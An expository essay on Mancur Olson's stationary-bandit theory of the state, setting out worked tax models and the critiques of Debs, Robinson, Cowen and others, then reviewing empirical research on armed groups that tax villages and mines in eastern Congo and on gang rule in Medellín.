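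Olson thought history broadly fitted this ranking. Most people lived under autocrats from soon after settled farming began until about the French Revolution, and civilization advanced a long way under them. He also observed that a disproportionate share of the most remarkable advances came from less autocratic places, such as Athens, the Roman Republic, the cities of northern Italy and the seventeenth-century Netherlands. The comparison is loose, since those places differed from their neighbours in many other ways, including how much they traded.

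### Rulers who also earn a living

In Olson's theory, democratic politicians are as selfish as autocrats. A party needs only a majority to win, so it can tax everybody and give the proceeds to its own voters. Even so, Olson showed that a majority that controls taxation will set a lower tax rate than an autocrat would.

In a country where the revenue-maximizing tax rate is one-third, the last dollar that an autocrat collects lowers national income by three dollars. His third of that loss is a dollar, so he breaks even. A majority that earned a third of the national income and set the same rate would also break even on tax revenue, but its members would lose a dollar of their own earnings. Because its members earn income as well as collect taxes, the majority has a more encompassing interest than the autocrat, and it can raise its total income by cutting taxes.

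Let s be the ruling group's share of market income. Its total share of national income is s + (1 − s)t, because it earns the fraction s and takes the fraction t of what everyone else earns. An autocrat has s = 0. In the example above, a group with s = 0.2 sets a tax rate of 0.375 and takes a surplus of about 78. Its members also keep about 78 of their own earnings after tax, and everyone else keeps about 312, compared with 200 under the autocrat.

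From s = 1/3 upward, the group takes no surplus. At a tax rate of a quarter, which is just enough to pay for 225 of public goods, raising one more unit of revenue would lower people's combined after-tax earnings by 3, of which 1 goes in tax and 2 is lost because people produce less. A group that earns a third of all market income would bear 1 of those 3, which is exactly what it would gain, and a group that earns more than a third would lose. So the group taxes only to pay for public goods, and treats people who have no power as well as it treats itself.

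McGuire and Olson called such a ruling group a super-encompassing interest and proved that, under their assumptions, one must exist. McGuire explains that the larger the rulers' share of market income, the less they want to tax for their own benefit, and that at some share below 100 percent, the rate they would choose for this purpose falls to zero. But a government with no tax revenue cannot provide the public goods that production requires. At some smaller share, the rulers' preferred tax rate must therefore raise just enough to pay for public goods. In the example, this happens at s = 1/3, and the rate falls to zero at s = 1/2.

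The one-third threshold is specific to this formula. In one of Olson's examples, a majority that earns three-fifths of the national income still finds it worthwhile to transfer another fifth to itself. The result also depends on the rulers' share of income, not of votes. A small class of landowners that earned enough of the national income would behave as well as a government of everyone, while a large majority of poor voters that earned very little of it might not. The result also gives little support to democracies run by small parties and lobbies. Olson noted that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's income-earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, such a group will keep seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the group gains.

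This benevolence depends on the rulers having to pay the taxes they impose. Suppose that a group with a third of market income in the example could exempt itself. It would then tax everyone else at one-half and spend all the revenue on public goods, but that spending would fall from 225 to about 178. The group's own income would rise from 225 to about 356, while everyone else's would fall from 450 to about 178. The rulers would still have a large stake in the country's income, but that stake would no longer protect anyone else from them.

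McGuire examined a similar case, which he called internal colonization. One national or ethnic group controls the government and can set different taxes and provide different public goods for a second group inside the same borders. The rulers care about their own people's welfare and treat them as a consensual government would. They treat the second group just as a selfish autocrat would, setting taxes to maximize revenue and providing only the public goods that repay their cost in revenue. If the second group yields enough revenue, the first pays no tax. A country could therefore govern most of its inhabitants as an exemplary democracy while treating the rest as a stationary bandit would.

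The original model also treats the amount of labour as fixed, apart from the general loss that taxes cause. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) let people decide how much to work. People who become poorer sometimes work longer hours to make up for it. When they do, public goods are more productive, and an autocrat may provide more of them than a government of everyone would. Better roads therefore do not necessarily mean that a country's rulers take less. The modified model still has a threshold above which rulers take no surplus.

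### An autocrat and a democracy taxing the same people

Azfar and McGuire (2002), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, proved that if a democracy and an autocrat competed peacefully to govern the same population, the democracy would shut itself down in the interest of its own voters. The table suggests that the democracy should win easily, since people keep more than three times as much under it.

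In their model, both governments can tax the same people and provide the same public goods, and each makes its choice taking the other's as given. Suppose the autocrat in the worked example already takes half of all income and spends 100. He lets his subjects elect a council, which considers an extra tax of 1 percent to pay for more public goods. The tax would raise about 4, and the extra public goods would add about 8 to national income. But the tax would also discourage work, which would reduce national income by about 8. National income would stay at about 400 and the subjects would keep 196 instead of 200, so the council serves them best by not adding the tax.

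The gain and the loss cancel in general because, at the autocrat's best choice, he has nothing to gain from taxing slightly more and spending all of the extra revenue on public goods. If that change raised national income, he would already have made it to get his half of the increase. A democratic council that arrives later can only make the same change, which would leave national income where it was and reduce what people keep by the amount of the new tax.

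A democracy that was there first does no better. When an autocrat begins to tax its citizens, their total tax burden rises above what they would choose, so the democracy cuts its own taxes and public goods. The autocrat then raises his rate further. In Azfar and McGuire's example, which has the same form as the one above, the democracy has stopped providing any public goods by the time the autocrat's rate passes 41 percent, and he then raises it to 50 percent. They called this a Gresham's law of governance, after the saying that bad money drives out good.

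In Azfar and McGuire's model, people pay the autocrat because he can force them to, and the democracy cannot stop him. If it could protect taxpayers who refused to pay him, it could offer them something far more valuable than an extra road. Azfar and McGuire have therefore shown only that a democracy cannot get rid of an autocrat peacefully, by providing better services alongside his. Their model does not cover whether it could do so by force.

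The result also depends on the two governments being about equally good at providing public goods. Azfar and McGuire found that it holds if their productivity differs slightly, but may not if it differs a lot. They expected that an autocrat whose local governments were better at some tasks would tax the people himself and give those governments the money. They thought something like this had happened in Pakistan, when military dictatorships promoted local democracies.

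Azfar and McGuire disputed the idea that a minority can escape exploitation by a central government by electing a local government with its own power to tax. If the central government goes on taxing the region as heavily as suits it, the local government will have no reason to use that power. They concluded that reformers should restrain the central government instead, for example by giving minorities more say in its decisions. They also warned international agencies against taking local elections as a sign of reform, since a dictator loses nothing by allowing them.

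## When a ruler who stays still does harm

McGuire and Olson's autocrat expects to rule indefinitely, cares only about revenue and runs no risk of losing his throne by making the country richer. In their worked example, his subjects would also produce nothing without him, so any ruler is an improvement. Few real rulers fit this description, and a ruler who differs from it in even one way can do great harm without leaving his territory.

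### When seizing pays better than taxing

Olson reasoned that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more than the taxes it will bring him while he is in power. He values future taxes less than present ones because he is impatient and because he may not be there to collect them. If an asset yields the same tax every year, all its future taxes are worth roughly this much to him today:

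yearly tax yield ÷ (discount rate + yearly risk of losing power)

A ruler's discount rate measures his impatience. It is the percentage by which he marks down revenue for each year he has to wait for it. He taxes an asset if the discounted tax revenue is higher than the asset's value, and seizes it if the revenue is lower.

Suppose a ruler with a discount rate of 3 percent can either seize a herd of cattle worth 100 or tax it for 8 a year. If his yearly risk of losing power is 2 percent, the future taxes are worth 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160 to him, so he leaves the herd with its owner. If the risk is 10 percent, they are worth only about 62, so he takes the cattle. The two options are worth the same at a risk of 5 percent, which gives a ruler twenty more years in power on average. In this example, even a ruler who expected another fifteen years in power would seize the herd.

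The formula assumes that the ruler can sell or spend whatever he seizes for its full value. This is nearly true of cattle or silver, but much less true of an orchard that he can neither tend nor carry away. The formula also ignores the other owners, who may get scared and produce less. That gives him another reason to hold back, but he won't worry much about next year's production if he expects to fall soon. Likewise, a ruler gains by not repaying his debts if he will be gone before anyone refuses to lend to him again, and by printing money if he will be gone before prices rise. Olson wrote that a ruler who gives no weight to the future becomes a roving bandit.

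War can shorten a ruler's time horizon even if he is certain to go on ruling somewhere, because he has little reason to spare provinces he may lose next year. A military operation in eastern Congo had this effect on rebels there. For the same reason, Olson expected stationary banditry to have the greatest advantage where deserts, mountains or coasts gave a territory defensible frontiers. This seems to conflict with Tilly's account, in which war left tax offices behind, but both can be right if rulers build tax offices in the provinces they are confident of keeping and plunder the others.

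### Promises nobody can enforce

A ruler with a long horizon also needs his subjects to believe that he has one. Suppose a herd costs 100 and leaves its owner 6 a year after tax. If the owner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, the herd is worth 6 ÷ (0.03 + the yearly risk of seizure) to him, so he will buy it only if he thinks that risk is below 3 percent. Otherwise the ruler loses the tax on the herd, even if he would never have seized it.

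The ruler could promise not to seize anything, but Olson pointed out that nobody could hold him to it, because an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge in his country. He may sincerely mean to keep his word, but his subjects know that a plot against him could suddenly give him reason to plan only for the short term. Olson admitted that his model was "somewhat too sanguine" because it assumed that the autocrat had an indefinitely long planning horizon and that his subjects believed he did.

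Elected politicians often have even shorter horizons than autocrats. But Olson noted that people in stable democracies sign very long-term contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, because the courts will enforce them after today's politicians have left office. He knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had always respected property and contracts. Some poor countries had grown extraordinarily fast under a dictator with good policies, but the growth lasted for only one or two rulers.

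Reviewing Olson's posthumous book *Power and Prosperity*, Woodruff (2001) objects that a legal system can protect the powerful while leaving others defenceless. The United States Constitution, for example, did nothing to protect the property and contract rights of slaves or married women. A court that can overrule the government therefore protects only people whose rights it recognizes.

Autocrats have the same difficulty with succession. Olson argued that anyone strong enough to install the next ruler against all opposition could also remove the present one, so an absolute ruler cannot allow such a person to exist. When he dies, nobody has the authority to choose his successor. Olson thought this helped explain why hereditary monarchy was so common, even though the king's son is rarely the most talented candidate. People have less reason to fight over the throne if everyone expects the son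 to inherit it.

An heir can also lengthen the king's horizon. Suppose that 6 points of the king's 10 percent risk are the chance that he dies and his son succeeds him. If he cares about his son's revenue as much as his own, only the other 4 points count. The taxes on the herd are then worth about 114 to him instead of 62, so he now leaves the herd alone. His subjects therefore have a selfish reason to wish the king and his family long life, although an heir may not want to wait for the throne.

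Olson derived most of this himself, so it doesn't refute his theory. But it means the theory predicts good treatment only from rulers who are secure and whose subjects know they are secure.

### Rulers who survive by keeping a country poor

The formula treats a ruler's risk of losing power as outside his control. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, objects that a ruler's policies affect how long he rules, and that some dictators may stay in power because their economies grow slowly.

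Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and a foreign government offers to build him a port for free. The port would raise his revenue to 120, but it would also enrich merchants who could pay for a rebellion, raising his yearly risk of losing power from 2 percent to 4. If his discount rate is 3 percent, his position is worth 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 without the port and 120 ÷ 0.07, or about 1,714, with it, so he refuses. A less patient ruler, with a discount rate of 20 percent, would accept, because 120 ÷ 0.24 = 500 is more than 100 ÷ 0.22, or about 455. In this case the more patient ruler is worse for his subjects.

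The economist James Robinson reached a similar conclusion in *When is a State Predatory?* (1999). He argued that a regime may be more likely to oppose development the more encompassing its interest is and the more it values the future, because development tends to change who holds power. In a later version (2001), he showed that rulers tend to invest too little where power is very profitable and natural resources are plentiful, or where people lack the skills that would make public investment productive.

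Debs notes that the people who replace a dictator usually come from his own government, so officials, like merchants, can threaten him. A dictator can't run a country alone, so he has to give some authority to ministers and provincial governors. A governor whose province prospers has shown that he might make a better ruler. The dictator can stop governors from building up a following by moving them repeatedly.

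*On Dictatorships* (Debs 2007) describes several governments that moved their officials often. In Mughal India, nobles collected taxes from an assigned territory for at most three years, and sometimes for less than one, before they had to move on. Most Ottoman governors in the late sixteenth century stayed in a province for one to three years. In Zaire, President Mobutu moved his regional commissioners every year from 1967 to 1970 and every three years after that. His foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, was arrested in 1977, tortured and condemned to death, but was foreign minister again by 1979 and prime minister soon after.

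This made each official a roving bandit under a stationary ruler. The French traveller François Bernier imagined a Mughal noble asking why he should spend money on land he might lose at any moment, and concluding, "Let us draw from the soil all the money we can."

Debs built two models to explain why a ruler would accept this damage. In the first, nobody knows how able a governor is until he invests in his province and succeeds or fails. A ruler who is too strong to overthrow has nothing to fear from a successful governor, so he encourages investment. A ruler of middling strength would be overthrown by one, so he moves any governor who invests, and governors stop investing. Debs therefore warned foreign governments that a little help for a dictator's opponents may only give him more reason to hold the economy back, though help benefits the population if it makes him easy to replace.

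In the second model, the governor knows his own ability but the people don't. Suppose the throne is worth 100 to an able governor and 70 to a poor one, and leading a revolt costs 40. If a governor's post is worth 45, only an able governor would gain by revolting, so the people can trust that anyone who calls on them to rise is able. The ruler can prevent such a revolt by moving his governors around, and leaving them without income between posts, until the job is worth only 25. Poor governors would then gain from a revolt too, so the people can no longer tell whether a governor who calls on them to rise is able, and they stay at home. If moving governors doesn't make their job bad enough, the ruler may even pay for a useless project that makes the whole country poorer.

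Debs finds that a ruler can't rely on high pay to keep governors from revolting, though it might seem cheaper, because it has the same problem that Olson found with promises. If the money is due after the danger has passed, the ruler has no reason to pay it, and if he pays in advance, the governor can take the money and revolt anyway.

The historical evidence for these models is only suggestive. Debs points to the Mughal economy, which flourished under the conqueror Akbar, decayed under the weaker Aurangzeb and seems to have done fairly well under even weaker successors. But by Debs's own account, Akbar introduced the rotation of nobles and the system hardly changed until the end of Aurangzeb's reign, so it was in place during both the best years and the decline. Historians also disagree about how much harm the rotation did.

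Olson could reply that a ruler who has to keep his country poor to survive is not secure, and that Debs's strongest rulers behave as Olson's theory predicts. This is a fair answer to Debs, although it means that a long reign, such as Mobutu's of more than thirty years, is poor evidence of security. It is a weaker answer to Robinson, because the ruler who refuses the port is patient and fairly safe, and he refuses it to stay safe. So a longer horizon makes a ruler better for his subjects only if prosperity doesn't strengthen his rivals.

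### What Stalin wanted

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones. In *Are stationary bandits better?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he objects that Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power, or something more idiosyncratic, rather than profit. He adds that a ruler with a lot to lose may resist liberalization more fiercely, which is the same problem as in the port example.

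Olson knew that rulers want armies, prestige and territory as well as money. But armies cost money, so a ruler who wants them still has a reason to care about what his subjects produce. Olson considered Stalin an extreme example, and thought Stalinist governments obtained a larger share of their countries' output for their own purposes than any earlier regime had.

The Soviet archives mostly support Olson on this point. Gregory and Harrison (2005) surveyed the archival research in *Allocation under Dictatorship* and concluded that Stalin aimed to maximize the surplus of output over consumption. He took a long enough view to put investment first unless war was imminent. He also watched workers' consumption closely because he feared they would revolt if it fell too low.

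Other research from the archives fits Cowen better. *Commissars and cars* (Lazarev and Gregory 2003) examines 557 requests for cars and trucks that Soviet organizations sent in 1933 to a three-man commission under Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government. Lazarev and Gregory found that the commission's choices looked like gifts in return for loyalty, and they rejected the alternative that it was trying to raise production. Communist Party bodies asked for 3 percent of the vehicles requested and got 12.5 percent of those granted, while heavy industry asked for 2.2 percent and got 1.1. But the government distributed most vehicles through its quarterly plans, which gave heavy industry about 18 percent and the Party less than 1. Lazarev and Gregory could not separate political from economic motives in those plans. Stalin's government may therefore have planned for growth while keeping a reserve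 of vehicles to secure loyalty.

Stalin also killed huge numbers of people who could have worked for him. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) argues that this could have been rational. A dictator with poor information about who his enemies are may knowingly kill innocent people to reach the guilty. He loses a taxpayer with each death, but one taxpayer matters very little to him compared with his own survival.

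Cowen's objection limits the theory only for rulers who care little about revenue or anything it can buy. Stalin's case suggests a worse problem. Even a ruler who wants revenue may leave his subjects almost nothing if he can tax them without discouraging work. In the worked example, the autocrat takes no more than half of all income because a higher rate would make people produce too little. In Olson's account, as Woodruff describes it, Stalin avoided this limit through low piece rates and high prices for necessities. These took most of what workers produced up to the point where they could feed themselves, but left them a larger share of anything they produced beyond it. Workers had to work hard to eat and still gained by working harder.

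### Worse off than under anarchy

In the model presented in *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001), rulers who tax for their own benefit can leave both output and popular welfare lower than under either anarchy or organized banditry. Olson had assumed that an autocrat's subjects are better off than under anarchy. Even a ruler's ability to protect his subjects can make them worse off, once he adjusts their taxes to take advantage of it. He also chooses the public goods that raise the most revenue, which may not be the ones that help people most. For example, he might dig a canal for grain that his collectors can easily count and neglect the footpaths that pedlars use.

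An earlier version of the paper, Moselle and Polak (1997), adds that a ruler can profit from corrupt deals with bandits that reduce output and welfare. Its conclusions remain fairly pessimistic even when the ruler is long-lived and his subjects form expectations about his taxes, so the harm is not due only to a short time horizon.

*Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) uses a different, simple model to show how a ruler can make things worse. Each of 1,000 people could produce 1 unit by working full time. Under anarchy, a farmer divides his time between growing food and guarding it, and he keeps a share of his crop equal to the share of his time he spends on guard. He does best by spending half his time on each, which lets him grow half a unit and keep a quarter of a unit. Farmers turn to banditry until both occupations yield the same amount, which happens when there are 500 farmers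 and 500 bandits.

A ruler now arrives and hires guards, who drive out the bandits. The farmers still have to guard their crops, because nothing stops the ruler's men from taking them. If his men are no better at taking crops than the bandits were, each farmer still ends up with a quarter of a unit, and the ruler takes the whole gain from ending banditry. But if his men are better at it, a farmer who spends half his time on guard might keep only a quarter of his crop instead of half. Farmers would then guard more and grow less.

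| | Farmers | Bandits | Guards | Total output | Ruler keeps | Everyone else gets, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 500 | 500 | 0 | 250 | – | 0.25 |
| Ruler who takes no more easily than bandits | 800 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 150 | 0.25 |
| Ruler who takes more easily than bandits | 900 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 152 | 0.15 |

The more effective ruler gains only 2 units, while his subjects lose about two-fifths of their income. Output is still higher than under anarchy, so economic growth after a conquest does not prove that the conquered people gained from it. In this model, they lose whenever the ruler is better than bandits at taking what they have, which seems realistic for a government with a census and tax collectors in every village.

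The comparison also depends on how bad anarchy is. In the worked example of McGuire and Olson's model, the autocrat leaves his subjects 200. If they could have maintained enough order among themselves to produce and keep 250, his arrival would have left them 50 worse off.

Robert Higgs, an economist who reviewed *Power and Prosperity*, thought Olson had exaggerated the horrors of anarchy. He pointed to Somalia, which had no national government for most of the 1990s. A 1999 United Nations report still found about half of its territory peaceful. *Anarchy and Development* argues that the poorest countries often have to choose between a predatory government and none, and that many such governments do more harm than good. Somalia shows that people can live without a national government, but a fair test of whether they are better off would compare their lives without one to their lives under the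 last one.

These models show that self-interest is not enough to make a settled ruler better than none. Olson's defenders can still say that anarchy is usually terrible and that a ruler who ends it usually helps, since the models contradict neither claim.

### Do democracies really tax less?

Olson also argued that a majority in control of the government would tax less heavily than an autocrat. The economist Eli Dourado checked this against data from 162 countries and found the opposite. He estimates in *An Olsonian puzzle* that in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 percent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 percent. He got a similar result using tax burdens instead of spending.

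Olson had warned against concluding that democracies necessarily redistribute less than dictatorships. Lobbies often get their way in real democracies, and they are much less restrained than the majority in his model. With this caveat he avoids making a false prediction about every democracy, but he also concedes that his ranking may not describe the ones that exist.

A better defence is that official budgets miss much of what autocrats take. Stalin collected a great deal through wages and prices rather than official taxes. Woodruff objects to Olson's assumption that autocrats live only on taxes, because their families often own large businesses. A president whose brother has the only licence to import cement can take money from builders without raising taxes. Dourado's figures also count spending on schools and pensions in the same way as spending on palaces, but Olson's theory is about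 how much rulers take for themselves.

Dourado's result may also arise because many autocrats have too few officials to collect taxes at the revenue-maximizing rate that Olson's comparison assumes. Olson's ranking doesn't correctly predict the taxes that governments report. It could still be right about how much rulers keep for themselves, but we can't tell from Dourado's data.

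## Armed groups that tax: evidence from Congo and Medellín

Official budgets show little of what rulers take, and the first states have none to study, because states created the statistics. Archaeologists have trouble finding even traces of battles. Most organizations that tried to become states failed, and the surviving records overrepresent those that succeeded. Economists have therefore turned to armed groups that tax people today. People living under these groups can say what they pay and what they get for it, and researchers can study groups that fail as well as those that last.

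The Democratic Republic of the Congo has many such groups, because its government lost control of large areas in the east in the 1990s. One of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census in each village and collected a monthly poll tax, a charge on each person, using a token system much like the Belgian colonial state's. It also took a tenth of businesses' turnover, a rate it set to compete with the government's. It had its own anthem, ran monopolies on beer and cigarettes, and punished theft and tax evasion.

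*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) describes the NDC-R and reconstructs what armed groups did at 239 villages and 411 mines each year from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewing six to eight households in private and training local experts to compile a history of the area. They then compared the households' accounts with the experts' history and corrected the errors they found. The data still depend on memories of events up to twenty years earlier.

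### Wealth that can be hidden

In early 2000, Sony announced it would release the PlayStation 2 for Christmas. The console used coltan, an ore mined in eastern Congo, and processing firms rushed to buy it. The price of coltan rose from about $90 to $590 per kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose later, especially after 2006, when investors were looking for a safe asset. By 2012 gold cost up to six times as much as before.

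A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore away in bags weighing up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can tax it by blocking the road out of the mine. A gold miner finds at most 10 grams a day and can hide it by swallowing it, so the group would collect very little gold at a roadblock. But the miner's family spends the money from the gold in their village, which is on average ten hours' walk from the mine, and a group that settles there can tax the people and the market stalls.

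To test whether armed groups responded to this difference, Sánchez de la Sierra compared places that had coltan or gold with places that didn't, as world prices changed. The study used American prices because armed groups could have affected local ones. When the price of coltan rose, groups took control of coltan mines, taxed the ore on its way out and protected the miners. Doubling the price raised a combined index of taxation, armed control and protection at the mines by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much places typically differ). The effect came mainly from mines near airstrips, since traders flew the ore out.

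When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in villages rather than at the mines. A doubling of the price made them 12 percentage points more likely to hold a monopoly of violence in a village and 15 points more likely to provide security there. They did not take control of gold mines significantly more often, but they did start charging miners for permission to work, a fee they could collect without finding the gold.

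Armed groups often fought for these places before they protected them. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. The groups also stayed after the boom, and control and taxation at the coltan mines took three to six years to fall back in line with other areas. Local traders stockpiled ore because they expected the price to recover, which kept local prices up, but Sánchez de la Sierra's analysis suggests that this does not explain why the groups stayed.

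The two minerals had opposite effects on administration. Doubling the gold price made a group that already ruled a village 9 percentage points more likely to run a tax administration there and 7 points more likely to run courts. Doubling the coltan price made it 8 points less likely to do either. Coltan can be taxed at a roadblock with only a few guards, so a group that can live off one has less reason to keep officials in the village. In Tilly's account, English kings also managed with a small fiscal staff because they could tax trade at the ports. People can hide what they earn from gold, so to tax them a group has to count them and watch what they spend.

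Wealth that is easy to tax can therefore attract a ruler while giving him little reason to build an administration. The theory that early states grew up around cereals, which farmers could not easily hide, explains why rulers were drawn to these places but not why they built administrations there.

### Which rulers helped

Sánchez de la Sierra recorded 615 episodes in which an armed group ruled a village, and he divided the groups into four types. Village militias were groups that villagers had formed themselves. Regional militias had begun the same way but had spread to places where they had weaker ties. External groups mostly represented foreign ethnic groups. The fourth type was units of the Congolese army whose members taxed villages illegally for their own profit.

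| Ruling group | Share of episodes | Leaders sharing the village chief's ethnicity | Households calling it legitimate | Years it provided village security | Years it ran a tax administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External groups | 37% | 19% | 17% | 29% | 68% |
| Army units | 26% | 18% | 69% | 72% | 16% |
| Regional militias | 19% | 29% | 20% | 28% | 68% |
| Village militias | 18% | 93% | 75% | 59% | 47% |

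The study's welfare index combined the number of cattle households acquired, the number of weddings a village held and the number of people who moved there. Weddings were included because they are expensive. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia, and 0.32 higher under an army unit, than with no armed ruler. External groups made no significant difference, although they ran tax administrations and courts in about two-thirds of their years in power. Organized taxation is therefore poor evidence that the people taxed are better off.

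Sánchez de la Sierra explains this by arguing that militias and army units cared more about the population. The table only partly supports that explanation. The benefit of militia rule came from the regional militias, yet few households considered them legitimate. The village militias had the closest ties to the people they ruled but no measurable effect on welfare. They may have been too weak to protect anyone, in which case a ruler's strength mattered as well as his intentions.

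These comparisons could also be misleading if armed groups chose villages that were already doing well. To address this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace settlement, signed at Sun City in South Africa, under which many groups left their villages at about the same time. The estimated benefit of militia rule then rose to 0.71 standard deviations. Most of this benefit came from immigration, while the effect on weddings was uncertain and there was no effect on cattle. Immigration shows that a village was more attractive than the places people had left, but in a war those places may have been terrible. So the militias probably made their villages safer than the alternatives, but the evidence that they made them richer is much weaker.

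### When rebels could no longer tax

Olson claimed that rulers restrain themselves because they expect to tax the same people again. A price boom is a poor test of this claim because it makes a territory more valuable to its ruler but also attracts rivals who may take it from him. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025) uses a better test, a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing villages but left them close enough to rob the villagers.

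The rebels were factions of the FDLR, a mainly Hutu group from Rwanda. From 2005 they settled in the Basile chiefdom in eastern Congo and came to control most of it. They collected a poll tax in 94 percent of their villages and road tolls in 83 percent, and the average household paid them about $65 a year. The villages they controlled suffered attacks about half as often as other villages. In one area the chiefs had asked the FDLR's leaders for protection, and the leaders sent five or six fighters to each village in weekly shifts. But the same factions pillaged villages they did not control, so the chiefs were asking for protection from people who might otherwise have robbed them.

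In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Kimia II, an operation against the FDLR. About 22,000 Congolese and 8,000 UN soldiers faced at most 4,000 fighters, who left the villages of Basile without a fight and moved to camps in the nearby forest. The army then failed to guard many of the villages it had taken. The Congolese government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so it is unlikely that rising violence in Basile caused the operation rather than the other way round.

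Henn and colleagues found that the rebels returned to pillage the villages they had taxed. The yearly chance of an FDLR attack on one of these villages rose by 24 percentage points, from about 7 percent. The chance of a kidnapping rose by 23 points, of plunder by 20 and of rape by 12. The kidnappers typically forced their captives to carry the stolen goods. The attacks continued for four to five years, until the army had established firmer control and the rebels moved to another province.

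The defeated rebels seem to have attacked villages mainly to rob them, rather than to win them back or to punish people for siding with the army. Villagers described pillage as a motive in about nine-tenths of the additional attacks, and attempts at conquest did not increase. The rebels, who kept informants in the villages, disproportionately robbed richer households and did not single out officials or relatives of the chief. Henn and colleagues also interviewed 22 of the rebels, who described 51 attacks and gave pillage as the motive for 42.

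The rebels had a good financial reason not to pillage the villages they ruled. A pillage brought in goods worth about $5,465 on average, while taxes from a typical village were worth about $1,490 a month. A group that expected to go on taxing for more than 3.7 months would therefore earn more from taxes than from pillage. This is a simple version of the choice between seizing and taxing a herd. It leaves out the ruler's impatience and assumes that a pillaged village pays no more tax. If the village could still pay some tax, pillage would cost the rebels less and the break-even point would come later.

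After the rebels left, the average village's yearly tax fell from $17,902 to $10,620, most of which now went to state officers, who collected it informally. Even counting what the rebels stole, the average household kept about $24 more a year. Henn and colleagues point out that the operation made villagers better off only if they would accept that sum in exchange for several years of much greater danger. The lower taxes lasted longer than the attacks, so the trade became more favorable with time, but few people would have chosen it at the start.

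The evidence for Basile comes mainly from 18 villages and a single operation, but it is some of the most direct support for Olson's theory. The rebels were largely the same people before and after the operation, and they turned to attacking villages once they could no longer tax them.

The Sun City settlement had returned territory to the state without this effect. It gave militias and the RCD, the largest external group, a place in the national army. Participating rebels controlled about 90 percent of the affected villages before the settlement and less than 10 percent within three years. The share of these villages suffering violence fell from 30 percent to less than 10 percent.

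But the settlement also showed that people who took up arms could be rewarded with government posts. New armed groups multiplied in the following years, and some openly demanded positions for people from their region. Former rebels kept their own chains of command within the army, and mutinies became more common. Henn and colleagues argue that the settlement encouraged all this, but their only evidence is its timing and the work of other researchers. The settlement ended a war and involved different groups, so comparing it with Kimia II can't show that bargaining would have worked better against the FDLR.

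### Gangs next door to the police

The Congolese groups mostly ruled where the state was absent. Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a well-funded government and about as many police per resident as Los Angeles. It also has around 350 street gangs, called combos, and almost every low- or middle-income neighbourhood has one. A typical combo has 15 to 40 paid members, controls a few blocks and earns most of its money by selling drugs. Many also break up fights, punish thieves and collect debts. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in 2019 and found that in 31 percent of low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, the combo responded to such problems more often than the state did.

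Because the gangs and the city compete in the same streets, residents can compare their prices. Businesses that pay a gang for security typically give it about $2 a week, or 3 percent of their profits, while city taxes take about 6 percent. Only 27 percent of businesses called the gangs' fees too high, compared with 54 percent for city taxes. The gangs would do fairly well on price in Tilly's test for a legitimate protector, though the city also has to pay for schools and roads. They do worse on the rest of the test, because about half of the respondents expected threats or violence if they refused to pay, and the gangs' drug sales cause some of the disorder that residents want protection from.

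The usual explanation for gang rule is that gangs govern where the state does not, so they should govern less when the state comes closer. Blattman and colleagues tested this using a change Medellín made in 1987, when it replaced its six districts with sixteen. Police stations and offices for settling disputes served only their own district, so two neighbouring blocks that had used the same offices could now be on opposite sides of a border, one assigned to offices farther away. Over the next two decades the city increased its security spending almost twentyfold, and the block closer to its offices was better placed to benefit.

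The researchers compared pairs of blocks within 300 metres of the new borders. In the median pair, one block was about 400 metres closer to its offices than the other was to its own. Residents of the closer block reported 24 percent more governing by the combo and 11 percent more by the state, though the difference for the state could be due to chance. Most combos' territories extend across these borders, so the result mainly shows where within its territory a gang chose to govern more. There are no block-level records of gangs from before 1987, but combos seem to have done little governing until the 2000s, when they began selling drugs locally.

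In interviews, several gang leaders explained this by saying that fees were not their main reason for governing. They said quiet streets gave the police less reason to come, and police scare off customers and seize drugs. The survey results fit this account, since gangs responded most strongly to the state where a block's location made drug sales likely to be profitable, and hardly at all elsewhere. The leaders also believed that governing well made residents loyal, but there was no sign of this in the survey. Near drug markets, people in blocks closer to the state thought less of both the state and the gang.

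A combo thus has a narrower interest in its neighbourhood than Olson's stationary bandit, who gains when his subjects produce more. The most profitable combos sell their drugs to wealthier people from other parts of the city. A combo needs its neighbours to be quiet but gains little if they prosper, which may be why combos almost never build anything for them.

This interest still seems to restrain Medellín's gangs. Gangs in El Salvador, which has almost no retail drug trade, have provided little order and extorted heavily. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the lack of drug income explains the difference, though two countries are not much evidence. They warn that if Medellín cut its gangs' drug revenue, for example by legalizing drugs, the gangs might treat residents worse. The FDLR treated the villages of Basile worse when it lost its tax revenue.

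The city has also tried to compete with the gangs by sending more civilian staff. In an experiment that began in 2018, it greatly increased the work of its officials in 40 of 80 small areas for 20 months, without adding police. *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's attention to these areas rose at least tenfold, yet on average residents barely noticed. The state's legitimacy rose by about 10 percent where the state had already been relatively strong. Where gangs had been stronger, officials were less likely to keep their promises, and residents' opinion of the state did not improve.

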